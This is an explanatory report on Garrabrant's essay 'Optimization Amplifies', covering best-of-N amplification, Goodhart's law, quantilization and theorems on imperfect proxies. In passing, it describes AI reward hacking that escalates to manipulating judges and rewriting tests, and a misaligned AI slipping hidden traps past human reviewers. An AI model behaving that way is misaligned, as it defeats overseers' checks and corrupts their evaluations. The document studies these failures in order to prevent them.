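# Garrabrant's "Optimization Amplifies": why small errors in a goal can decide the outcome

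## The 2018 post and its argument

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers want. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, worked on it in 2018 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. On 27 June of that year, Garrabrant published a short essay, *Optimization Amplifies*, on the web forum LessWrong. According to Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI-risk podcast AXRP (2021), Garrabrant also wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper about advanced machine learning systems, with four co-authors.

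Outsiders often ask MIRI why its researchers worked on pure mathematics instead of running experiments to find out what works, given their belief that badly aligned AI could end the world and that there might not be much time. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter #13*, mentions some of the topics, none of which looks urgent: how an AI system could trust a changed version of itself, how a reasoner with limited computing power should treat mathematical facts it hasn't worked out, and how to reason about counterfactuals. Researchers at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, also talked of "proofs" that an AI system has some desired property. Garrabrant replies in the essay that optimization turns small probabilities into large ones and small errors into decisive ones, so the experimenter's usual standard of confidence is no longer good enough.

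Optimization here means searching a set of options and choosing the one that scores highest on some measure. A firm that interviews N applicants and hires the one with the best interview score is optimizing, and N roughly indicates the optimization strength, which is how selective the search is. The firm's true goal, G, is good work. The interview score, M, is a proxy, the measure the firm optimizes in place of the true goal. The error for each applicant is M − G. It can be small for nearly everyone but huge for the occasional applicant who interviews very well and then does no work.

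Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once someone optimizes the proxy. In extremal Goodhart, strong selection reaches unusual options where the proxy and the goal no longer go together. The result then depends largely on whether a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution (a bell curve), as with personal fortunes but not adult heights. The 2018 post mentions neither Goodhart's law nor security mindset, the habit from computer security of seeking strong reasons why a system cannot fail instead of patching the failures one has imagined. Garrabrant and others connected the argument to these ideas elsewhere.

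### The puzzle of 82,000

The post opens with a puzzle about finding the smallest number above 1 whose digits are all 0s and 1s in every base from 2 up to n. The answer is 2 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3, and 4 for n = 4. For n = 5 it jumps to 82,000.

| Base | 82,000 in that base |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10100000001010000 |
| 3 | 11011111001 |
| 4 | 110001100 |
| 5 | 10111000 |
| 6 | 1431344 |

As the last row shows, 82,000 fails in base 6. In Garrabrant's telling, a mathematician asked for the answer for n = 6 replies that this is an open problem. A scientist replies that there is obviously no such number, and supports this with an estimate.

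The estimate starts by counting candidates. A number with d digits in base 6 has two choices in each place if only 0s and 1s will do, so there are at most 2ᵈ candidates of that length (half as many, strictly, because the first digit has to be a 1). Each of them needs at least d digits in base 5. A base-5 digit has five possible values, and if these turn up about equally often, each digit is a 0 or a 1 with chance 2/5. A given candidate therefore passes the base-5 test with a chance of roughly (2/5)ᵈ at most, and the expected number of successes among all the candidates of length d is no more than about

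2ᵈ × (2/5)ᵈ = (4/5)ᵈ.

Each added digit multiplies the expected number by at most 0.8. The factor is actually about 0.72, because a number has about 11% more digits in base 5 than in base 6. The post's scientist leaves out bases 3 and 4, and including them lowers the factor to about 0.15.

The scientist adds that people have checked every number up to 2,000 digits. Even with the generous factor of 4/5, the expected number of solutions beyond that point is less than 10⁻¹⁹³. Other searches went much further. Mondot (2008), in *A146025*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), covered bases 2 to 5 up to 2⁶⁵⁵²⁰, which has nearly 20,000 decimal digits. In 2015 Alex Klinkhamer took the search to 11 million digits in a week of computing. The searches found only 0, 1 and 82,000. Any solution for bases 2 to 6 must also work in bases 2 to 5, so they would have found those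 too.

Garrabrant rightly puts "probability" in quotation marks here, because the number either exists or doesn't, and no random process produced its digits. The estimate treats the digits as if they were random, which raises the question of how far to trust it.

A neighbouring case suggests that this reasoning can be trusted quite far. If only bases 3 and 4 count, it predicts infinitely many solutions, with the number below N growing roughly like N to the power 0.13. Burrell and Yu (2019), in *Digit expansions of numbers in different bases*, counted these solutions up to more than a hundred base-4 digits and found that the counts fit this rate. They also proved that the growth is no faster. Adding base 5 makes the predicted exponent negative, so there should be only finitely many solutions.

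Still, the estimate would have missed 82,000 itself. There are 128 numbers with eight base-5 digits that are all 0s and 1s, and the same kind of estimate gives about a 1% chance that at least one of them also passes in bases 3 and 4. One of them, 82,000, does. The scientist's method gives only likelihoods, and things with a 1% chance do sometimes happen.

The weak point is the assumption that a number's digits in different bases are unrelated. *Integers with small digits in multiple bases* (2025) relies on the same assumption for a related problem, and gives an obvious case where it fails, when one base is a power of another. There are also milder links, such as that a number ending in 0 or 1 in base 6 also ends in 0 or 1 in base 3. The post's estimate uses bases 5 and 6, which share no factor, so that kind of link doesn't arise. But the chance that they are related in some other way nobody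 has noticed is surely much bigger than 10⁻¹⁹³. The scientist can be only as confident in the estimate as in the assumption, and it takes a mathematician to test the assumption properly.

Burrell and Yu proved that the count of numbers up to n with only 0s and 1s in bases 4 and 5 grows more slowly than any positive power of n, however small. This bound also applies to the post's puzzle, but it still allows infinitely many solutions. A proof that no numbers except 0, 1 and 82,000 have only 0s and 1s in bases 3, 4 and 5 would settle the puzzle, because 82,000 has other digits in base 6.

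OEIS's *A258107*, the entry for the puzzle itself, stops at 82,000. A 2016 comment there, still in place in November 2025, describes the absence of further terms as a plausible but unproven conjecture. An old comment like this is now weaker evidence that a conjecture is still open. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a 2026 announcement, reports that AI models have settled 160 of 492 open OEIS conjectures that a DeepMind team had translated into the proof language Lean.

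### From the puzzle to AI

According to Garrabrant, the mathematician and the scientist are both right. People who enjoy proofs can look for one, and people who just want the right answer should listen to the scientist. Garrabrant argues that if you had to choose between destroying the world with a probability of 1% and destroying it if a number above 2 with the base-6 property exists, you should take the second option without waiting for a proof.

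Garrabrant rejects the same lesson for AI alignment because of what optimization does. Applied to AI, the lesson would be that the world needs scientists, since time may be short and a good estimate beats a proof that arrives too late. He would accept this reasoning if the threat were an asteroid, a plague or global warming.

Suppose one applicant to a firm in 10,000 is a fraud, and frauds give the best interviews. If the firm interviews twenty people, it will almost never meet a fraud, and its director can reasonably call the interview a sound test. If it interviews a million, about a hundred will be frauds, and it will hire one of them. The test and its failure rate are the same in both cases, but the larger search is far more likely to select a fraud. This depends on frauds interviewing well. If they interviewed badly, the larger search would screen them out. The post makes its own case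 with two small calculations on random numbers. In one, a value that a single draw would almost never reach becomes nearly certain when the search takes the best of enough draws. In the other, a tiny shift in the target moves the result of a strong search from one end of the range to the other but barely changes the result of a weak one.

In what Garrabrant calls a very rough approximation, scientists are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians are good at telling 99.99% from 100%. Someone who wants a roughly correct answer can usually ignore the second distinction, because nothing is searching for the remaining 0.01%. Under strong optimization, the search can end up in exactly that 0.01%. Garrabrant therefore argues that strong optimization makes a mathematician's precision necessary even for a result that is only *approximately* right.

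The contrast is a caricature, and the post's own puzzle fits it badly. The scientist in the puzzle reaches a figure much closer to certainty than 99.99%, but has no guarantee that the assumption behind it holds. It may be better to say that the scientist measures how often something fails under the conditions tried so far, while the mathematician works out which conditions the answer depends on.

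The post ends with three notes to prevent misreadings. In the first, Garrabrant claims that "any optimization at all messes with small probabilities and errors drastically". This is a stronger claim than the familiar one that an attacker who looks for a weakness will make a small chance of failure large. Selection alone harms the hiring firm, even if no one, including the frauds, is targeting it in particular.

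In the second note, Garrabrant says that alignment does need scientists, but that it also needs other people, and that the scientists would benefit from paying some attention to how mathematicians think. He adds that there is "a lot to be gained" from hands-on experiments.

In the third note, Garrabrant says that demanding a guarantee that an AI system will be safe would set an impossibly high standard. He aims instead for a deep formal understanding, closer to the "fully reduced" understanding that people have of steam engines or rockets. This is a little hard to reconcile with the references to 99.99% and 100% a few paragraphs earlier, and it changes the standard that the argument sets. Engineers can't prove that a given rocket won't explode, but they know why rockets fly and what would make one fail, and they can apply that knowledge to rockets that nobody has built yet. The steam engine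 is a slightly odd example, since engineers ran steam engines for about a century before there was a theory of heat to explain them.

### Reception, and an objection to the puzzle

Some readers praised the post, though it did not become one of the forum's favourites. Within a week, Shah summarized it and agreed with its argument, at least for a superintelligence far smarter than people, but doubted whether the argument applies to AI systems that grow more powerful step by step. In *10 posts I like in the 2018 Review*, published in January 2020, Ben Pace of the LessWrong team called it one of the most important ideas for thinking about AI alignment and said the first note was the best summary.

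The review in that title was a vote on the best LessWrong posts of 2018. Fifty-nine people took part, and "Optimization Amplifies" tied for 53rd out of 75 with 27 points. Garrabrant's "Embedded Agents", written with Abram Demski, came first with 209 points, and his "Robustness to Scale" tied for 15th.

Comments under the post were similarly mixed. One reader links people to it as one of the main explanations of the alignment problem. Another finds the simple models very helpful but wants alignment researchers to check them. A third reviewer dislikes the opening and thinks the puzzle supports the opposite of what Garrabrant wants. The reviewer argues that a number with the property either exists or doesn't, and that if it doesn't, building a superintelligence won't create one. Compared with the near-certain doom that some people expect from AI, staking humanity on there being no such number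 looks attractive, and there may be similar bets in alignment.

Most of this doesn't count against the post, which recommends the same bet. Garrabrant uses the puzzle as the case where precision isn't needed, and begins the argument about AI only after leaving the puzzle. Readers who take the puzzle as a model of alignment will find it backwards, and the post could have done more to prevent that misreading.

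The reviewer's last suggestion is harder to dismiss, because the scientist's estimate already adds up the chances of every candidate of every length. The total stays tiny because the chance per candidate shrinks faster than the number of candidates grows, so a superintelligence would gain nothing by searching all the integers. A similar argument for an AI system's safety, one that covered every option the system could reach, would also hold under strong optimization, even if it weren't a proof. Experiments usually yield something weaker, a failure rate over a sample of cases. That rate can be very low and still give little idea of what happens in the one case a hard search would pick.

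## What the two calculations prove

*Optimization Amplifies* states the results of its two calculations in words, without formulas. This report adds the derivations, tables and bounds below, and the example of a rare error. Both results are correct, but neither involves a proxy whose error does the designer much harm, so it takes more work to see what they imply for a slightly wrong goal.

### The best of N draws

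The first calculation uses the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw exceeds 4 with a probability p of about 0.003%. (The post has 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from 0 in either direction. The slip makes no difference to the argument.) If a search draws N numbers and keeps the largest, the result stays below 4 only if every draw does, which has probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The largest therefore exceeds 4 with probability

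1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

| N | Chance that the largest exceeds 4 | N × p, capped at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 95.8% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.999999% | 100% |

The chance that the search exceeds 4 passes 50% at about 22,000 draws. With a million draws, the number in Shah's summary of the post, the search fails to exceed 4 about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

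The last column of the table shows a general limit. Taking the best of N draws makes an event at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, whatever the event or the score. This is because a search can return a bad option only if at least one of its N draws is bad, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance for a single draw. For example, a single draw exceeds 6 about once in a billion times, so the best of a million draws still exceeds 6 only about once in a thousand times.

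*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies this limit to a common way of using language models. One model writes N answers to the same question, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the one to return. If the second model misjudges pairs of typical answers at some small rate, its estimate of how often the returned answer would beat a typical one is off by at most N times that rate.

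We can also use the limit to find how low a measured failure rate has to be. In Garrabrant's rough division of labour, a scientist can establish that a failure has a probability of only 0.01%. That is low enough if the search takes the best of ten, because the chance of failure is still at most 0.1%. At N = 100 it could be as high as 1%, and from N = 10,000 the scientist's figure gives no guarantee. So a small failure probability p starts to be dangerous only as N approaches 1/p.

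N has a clear meaning only when a search draws its options at random from a fixed distribution. Training changes the distribution. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that training can make behaviour easy to reach even if it was extremely unlikely under the original model. A planner that works towards a high score step by step can also find options that random drawing would take an astronomical number of attempts to hit. For such systems, any equivalent N would often be so large that the limit rules nothing out.

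### A small shift in the target

In the second calculation, a search draws N numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and takes the one furthest from .499. Because .499 is slightly below the middle, 1 is .501 away from it and 0 is only .499 away. Any number above .998 is therefore further from .499 than every number below .499.

If at least one draw lands above .998, the search picks a number at the upper end. If none does, all the draws lie between 0 and .998. The target is exactly in the middle of that range, so the search is equally likely to end up on either side. The chance that no draw lands above .998 is (0.998)ᴺ, and half of this is the chance of ending up on the lower side. The search therefore picks the upper side with probability

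1 − ½(0.998)ᴺ.

For a target of .501 everything is mirrored, and the chance of the upper side is ½(0.998)ᴺ.

| N | Upper side, target .499 | Upper side, target .501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 59% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% |

With ten draws, nobody would notice that the target had moved. With 10,000, the move decides the result.

The precision with which someone must know the target to predict which end the search will pick grows in proportion to the number of draws, N, or by one decimal place for every tenfold increase. If the target lies a small distance δ below the middle, the probability of the upper side is very nearly 1 − ½e^(−2δN), which depends only on δ times N. A target .001 off centre therefore gives 93% with a thousand draws, and a target .000001 off centre gives the same 93% with a million. Knowing the target to six decimal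 places for a million draws is demanding, but it falls far short of certainty.

### Small everywhere or small on average

Suppose the true goal is distance from .501 and the designer writes down distance from .499 by mistake. A strong search on this proxy returns a number close to 1, whose true value is about .499. The best option is close to 0, with a true value of about .501. The designer gets a number at the wrong end of the range and loses .002, or 0.4% of the best available value.

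This holds well beyond the example. Suppose the proxy M and the true goal G differ by at most ε at every option. Let x be the option with the highest proxy score and y the one with the highest true value. Then

G(x) ≥ M(x) − ε ≥ M(y) − ε ≥ G(y) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because x has the highest proxy score. Optimizing the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε in value, however many options there are. The second calculation shows a jump in the outcome but not in its value.

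Ryan Carey makes a related point in his 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization*. If the harm that a proxy leaves out can never exceed some fixed amount, a designer might as well take the option that scores highest, because its true value is at most that amount below its score. Carey doesn't think such a limit is realistic for AI in general, since an AI system's actions could do astronomical good or harm.

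Garrabrant's example can't be defended by letting the two ends of the range stand for very different things, such as a cure at 0 and a poison at 1. The true goal would then no longer be distance from .501, and near 1 the proxy would be wrong by far more than .002. The search would do terrible damage because of that large error, not because of the small shift in the target.

What matters is how the error varies between options, not how large it is. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere. However large the constant is, the proxy still ranks every option correctly, so no amount of search does any harm. Tightening the chain of inequalities above shows that the loss is at most the error at the chosen option minus the error at the best option.

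The dangerous case is an error that is zero almost everywhere and huge at a few options. Suppose the true values of ordinary options follow the standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures them perfectly. But one option in 100,000 scores 10 on the proxy and has a true value of −100. Averaged over all options, the proxy is only 0.0011 too high. Someone who checks a thousand options at random has a 99% chance of finding no error.

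| N | Chance of choosing a bad option | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | −0.001 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | −6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | −100 |

At N = 100 the search does well, because the bad options lower its average by only about 0.1, from 2.5. At N = 1,000,000 there are around ten bad options among the draws, and the search has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of missing them all. Otherwise it picks one, with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −100. Between these two sizes, more search helps up to a few hundred draws and then hurts. Past about 3,500 draws the average true value is below zero, and the designer would do better to pick an option at random.

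This example supports Garrabrant much better than the post's second calculation. The average error is tiny and an ordinary test would probably miss the flaw, but a strong search finds it almost every time. If the proxy were instead off by at most 0.0011 at *every* option, the option chosen from a million draws could be at most 0.0022 worse than the best one drawn. Under strong optimization, we need to know the worst error among the options the search can reach, but a test on a random sample mostly measures the average error.

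### When the search doesn't favour the bad option

Like the frauds at the hiring firm, the bad options in the example are dangerous only because they score so well. If their scores followed the same distribution as the other options' scores, each draw would be equally likely to come out on top, and the search would choose a bad option with probability 1 in 100,000 at any N. N is therefore the most that the search can multiply this probability by, not the amount by which it always does.

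Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, bases a distinction on this difference. In one case, a badly aligned AI proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden traps. The AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. The danger remains even though only a small fraction of the possible actions would be devastating, and Shlegeris links to Garrabrant's post for that argument.

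Shlegeris thinks training is different. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, and isn't designed to produce a network that will turn on its makers. If half the networks it might arrive at were well aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. If dangerous networks are possible but rare, the risk depends on how rare they are. Shlegeris thinks alignment researchers often confuse the two cases, and admits doing so until a few days before writing the post.

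Garrabrant's first note, that any optimization drastically affects small probabilities and errors, is therefore too strong. A search that doesn't favor an unlikely outcome leaves its probability unchanged, and errors that are small everywhere do little harm even under optimization. But Shlegeris's term for the dangerous case, "being optimized against", is a bit too narrow, because the rare-error example involves no adversary.

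Indifference also has to be fairly exact. If bad options scored one standard deviation higher on average than the rest, they would be about 43 times as common among the options scoring above 4 as they are overall. In the example, their share would rise from 0.001% to about 0.04%, which is still small. Whether training is indifferent in this sense is an empirical question. If dangerous networks tend to get better training scores than safe ones, training favours them, even though nothing in the process is hostile.

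### Quantilization

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting the amplification with a quantilizer. It uses a distribution of options that the designer trusts, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction f, and chooses at random from those. With f = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as f shrinks towards 0 it approaches an ordinary optimizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A person trading normally would almost never do what it takes to crash the market, so a quantilizer based on such people would be unlikely to do it either.

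The guarantee follows from the same reasoning as the limit of N. Let c be the average amount by which the proxy overestimates the true value across the trusted distribution. Choosing from the top fraction f makes any option at most 1/f times as likely as before, so the average overestimate for the chosen option is at most c/f. Garrabrant and Abram Demski explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that in the worst case, all the overestimation is in the top fraction. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy score.

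In the rare-error example c is 0.0011, so with f = 1% the average overestimate is at most 0.11. The quantilizer picks a bad option 0.1% of the time, and the average true value of its choices is about 2.6. The best of 100 draws does nearly as well, since f plays the same role as 1/N. The quantilizer's advantage is that its average stays at 2.6 when the number of draws rises to a million, while the ordinary search's average falls to −100.

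*Quantilization*, a LessWrong reference page last edited in 2024, describes quantilization as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. For language models, that now looks too pessimistic. Sriraman and Block arrive at effectively the same rule, which draws N answers, keeps the top fraction 1/M, and returns one of those at random. This is easy to implement, and their bound on the harm from the second model's mistakes grows with M but not with N. They also prove that plain best-of-N does about as well with a well-tuned N, and they expect people to keep using it. However, they measure success by how often an answer beats a typical one, so a catastrophic answer counts the same as one slightly worse than typical. This measure is much too lenient for the kind of error in the table above.

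A similar rule works for an agent whose reward signal is wrong, or corrupt, in some states. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent that can stay in any state and chooses at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. Their bound on the agent's loss is lowest when the threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt, which is 0.99 if one state in 10,000 is corrupt. When corrupt states are rare, the agent does nearly as well as it could have.

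All of this depends on the trusted distribution. Garrabrant and Demski ask where it would come from, and how anyone would estimate c or decide how much risk to accept. They also worry that people will be tempted to keep lowering f. Each reduction seems to improve performance but raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

One obvious source for the distribution is a model trained to predict what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a reason for caution in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They prove that the common practice of penalizing an AI system for straying from such a model doesn't reliably control an advanced system when the model is a Bayesian predictor of the trusted person. They also fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem could plausibly arise in practice. Their result concerns the penalty,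 not quantilization, but a quantilizer that used the same kind of predictor would also rely on a prediction of what the person would do rather than on the person.

The guarantee also requires an average in which underestimates at some options can't cancel overestimates at others. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, considers proxies that can be wrong by any amount in either direction. If large errors cancel, the average error can be small even when the top fraction is full of disasters. In that setting, no quantilizer has any guarantee unless it simply imitates.

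Carey tested the method on three simple simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. Each had a flawed proxy, such as how far the robot leaned forward. In all three, systems trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, quantilization did clearly better only for the robot, with f = 1%. It did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee.

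Quantilizers also have trouble with long tasks. MIRI's announcement mentions that they behave poorly in repeated games, and simple arithmetic shows why. If a quantilizer with f = 10% makes ten choices in a row, each can be ten times likelier than under the trusted distribution, so a particular sequence of ten can be ten billion times likelier. The quantilizer could therefore carry out a plan that no person ever would, through steps that each look fairly normal. Garrabrant and Demski also point out that a quantilizer that builds or modifies other AI systems has no special reason to make them quantilizers too. Taylor answers that it would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the trusted distribution made that a bizarre thing to do, but then the safety of the whole arrangement again depends on the distribution.

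## Goodhart's law: theorems and experiments on imperfect goals

Less than a year after the post, Demski and Garrabrant cited it in *Embedded Agency* for the claim that optimization amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. They call this effect Goodhart's law, after a remark that the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary management in 1975.

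Three months before Garrabrant's post, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) described four ways a proxy can fail. According to MIRI's announcement of the paper, David Manheim helped write up a taxonomy that Garrabrant had already proposed.

### The four forms

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get better players than average, but not as good as their height suggests. In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain.

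A wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for can cause extremal Goodhart. Predictions of storm damage based on the gauge will be good on ordinary days but bad in the worst storms. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The standard example, possibly a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the forms tend to appear in a set order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A designer who has dealt with the regressional form may therefore have seen no sign of the adversarial one. They offer this as a rough rule, without a proof. It can't hold everywhere, since breeding cobras doesn't require a very powerful search, but it is more plausible for a single AI system whose search grows stronger. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large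 Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar escalation in language models, from padding answers to inventing the reasoning behind them, then to manipulating the judge and rewriting the tests. It lists "optimization amplification" as one of three causes.

### Tails

The simplest theorems take the proxy to be the goal plus an error, M = G + error. Suppose the goal follows a standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it, also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then the average true value of options that score m is

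E[G | M = m] = m / (1 + σ²).

In this setting, optimization doesn't amplify a small error. With σ = 0.1, about 99% of a score comes from the goal rather than the error, however high the score is. Choosing the best of N options by this proxy gives 99.5% of the value that a perfect measure would give, whether N is ten or a million. Even with σ = 1, when the error varies as much as the goal, the figure is 71%, and more search still helps.

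El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. The table compares two independent errors, both averaging 0.01, in a setting where the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One error follows an exponential distribution and the other follows a heavy-tailed power law, in which the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x^2.5. With either error, the proxy's correlation with the goal is above 0.999.

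| Share of options selected | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99 | 0.52 |

An option picked at random has an average true value of 0.5, so the last search has achieved almost nothing. The two proxies would look almost the same in a test on ordinary options. Making the power-law error smaller only postpones the decline. If the designer halves the error, the same decline happens once the search is about six times as selective.

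The difference comes from how far errors overshoot a given level. Exponential errors above any level exceed it by the same amount on average. For power-law errors, the average overshoot grows in proportion to the level, so in this example errors above 3 average 5. Among options that score above a high cutoff, those with low true values needed the largest errors, so they overshoot the most and get the highest scores. The proxy and the goal can then be negatively correlated among the top options, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of Goodhart's law.

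A heavy-tailed error is harmless if the goal has an even heavier tail. A few options are then so good that they get most of the very high scores, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between score and goal among the top options tends to 1.

They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective a search can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, it shouldn't be more selective than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits mark roughly where further selection stops helping, which may be far from where it does real damage. For the power-law proxy in the table, the rule gives a limit of about the top 3%, but the loss is still slight when selecting the top 1 in 10,000. In another of their examples, where the goal also has a power-law tail, the strong form appears only at around 1 in 4 million.

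An independent error can also do only limited harm. A better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to score above the threshold, so selecting on the proxy may gain nothing, but on average it can't do worse than choosing at random.

### Errors that go with bad options

That protection disappears if the error depends on the goal, as in the earlier example of rare options that score 10 but are worth −100. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so a designer who checked only the average and variance would find nothing wrong. But the error has a heavier tail among worse options, so the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

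Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true value above a high threshold m is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This grows with m whenever the goal varies more than the error, because c is then too small in magnitude to make a + c negative. So when the goal and the error are normally distributed, a small error is safe even if it depends on the goal, but a large one may not be. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score means a quarter of a point less true value on average.

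The second case combines a goal whose value can't fall below zero with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when that value is small. Strong selection then drives the value to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail doesn't always make the outcome worse.

Light tails don't guarantee success either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that selection raises the true value without limit if the error is independent, its tail thins out faster than any exponential, and the goal has no upper bound. But they also give a counterexample with dependent error. True values follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy measures them perfectly except between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with lucky noise,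 because options that are truly that good are much rarer. (The paper says that the average true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, since options near 1 need slightly less luck, but the search still stalls there.)

### Penalizing drift

Besides picking among a language model's answers, developers often train it to score well on a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. They penalize the language model for drifting from its starting point, to keep its answers among those the reward model scores reliably. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the trained model's answers.

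Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³. A new model could give answers scoring above 10,000 one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 15, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.02 nats. With normally distributed rewards of standard deviation 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats.

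The true value may not improve at all, since the model behaves as it did before 99.9% of the time. The trick works because KL divergence allows a few answers to become much more likely, in this case by a factor of a billion. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% could make them at most 100 times more likely.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing. Capping the reward would also block the trick, but a cap can introduce a new error into the goal. For example, if a trading system's reward capped both profits and losses, the system would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both exceeded the cap.

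### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable AI system about what they want before it could safely optimize. In their model, the agent knows exactly which outcomes each course of action would bring, and it takes the course with the highest average proxy score. The proxy and the true goal both depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. Each outcome's true value lies between −1 and 1.

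Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two agents. The first acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's goal, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The best average value such an agent can reach is V₀. The second knows the world perfectly but maximizes a goal unrelated to the designer's. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They consider situations where the second agent's average value, V̄, is close to zero and V₀ is well above it. They set a safety threshold, V†, between the two and call any average true value below it catastrophic. A system can therefore be useless without being catastrophic, and falling below V† takes competence.

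The theorem says that a proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D measures how far V† lies above V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the second agent's results. (Precisely, it is the KL divergence between two biased coins with those chances of heads.)

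The factor 1/p is there because the designer has to fix the proxy before knowing what will be possible. If only one outcome in a billion turns out to be attainable, the proxy has to identify a good outcome for each of about a billion situations, rather than just one good outcome.

For instance, if V† is 0.5 and the lower figure is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. If the information comes from people comparing pairs of answers, that takes at least 4 billion comparisons, since each gives at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger amounts, millions or billions of terabytes, for an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. They reason that describing one outcome in full might take terabytes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If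 one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to identify one.

The proof also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of an almost identical one. Real preferences don't work this way. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The bound then depends on how attainable a cell is. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme version they use, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is. This seems too pessimistic, because an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of events on the grid can usually produce something close to it.

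Garrabrant's claim is about small errors in a goal, but the proxy that fails here is more than slightly wrong. When values are independent across a vast set of outcomes, a proxy with too few bits contains almost no information about most of them. The theorem supports the view that goals are hard to specify in full, but leaves open whether a nearly complete goal would be safe.

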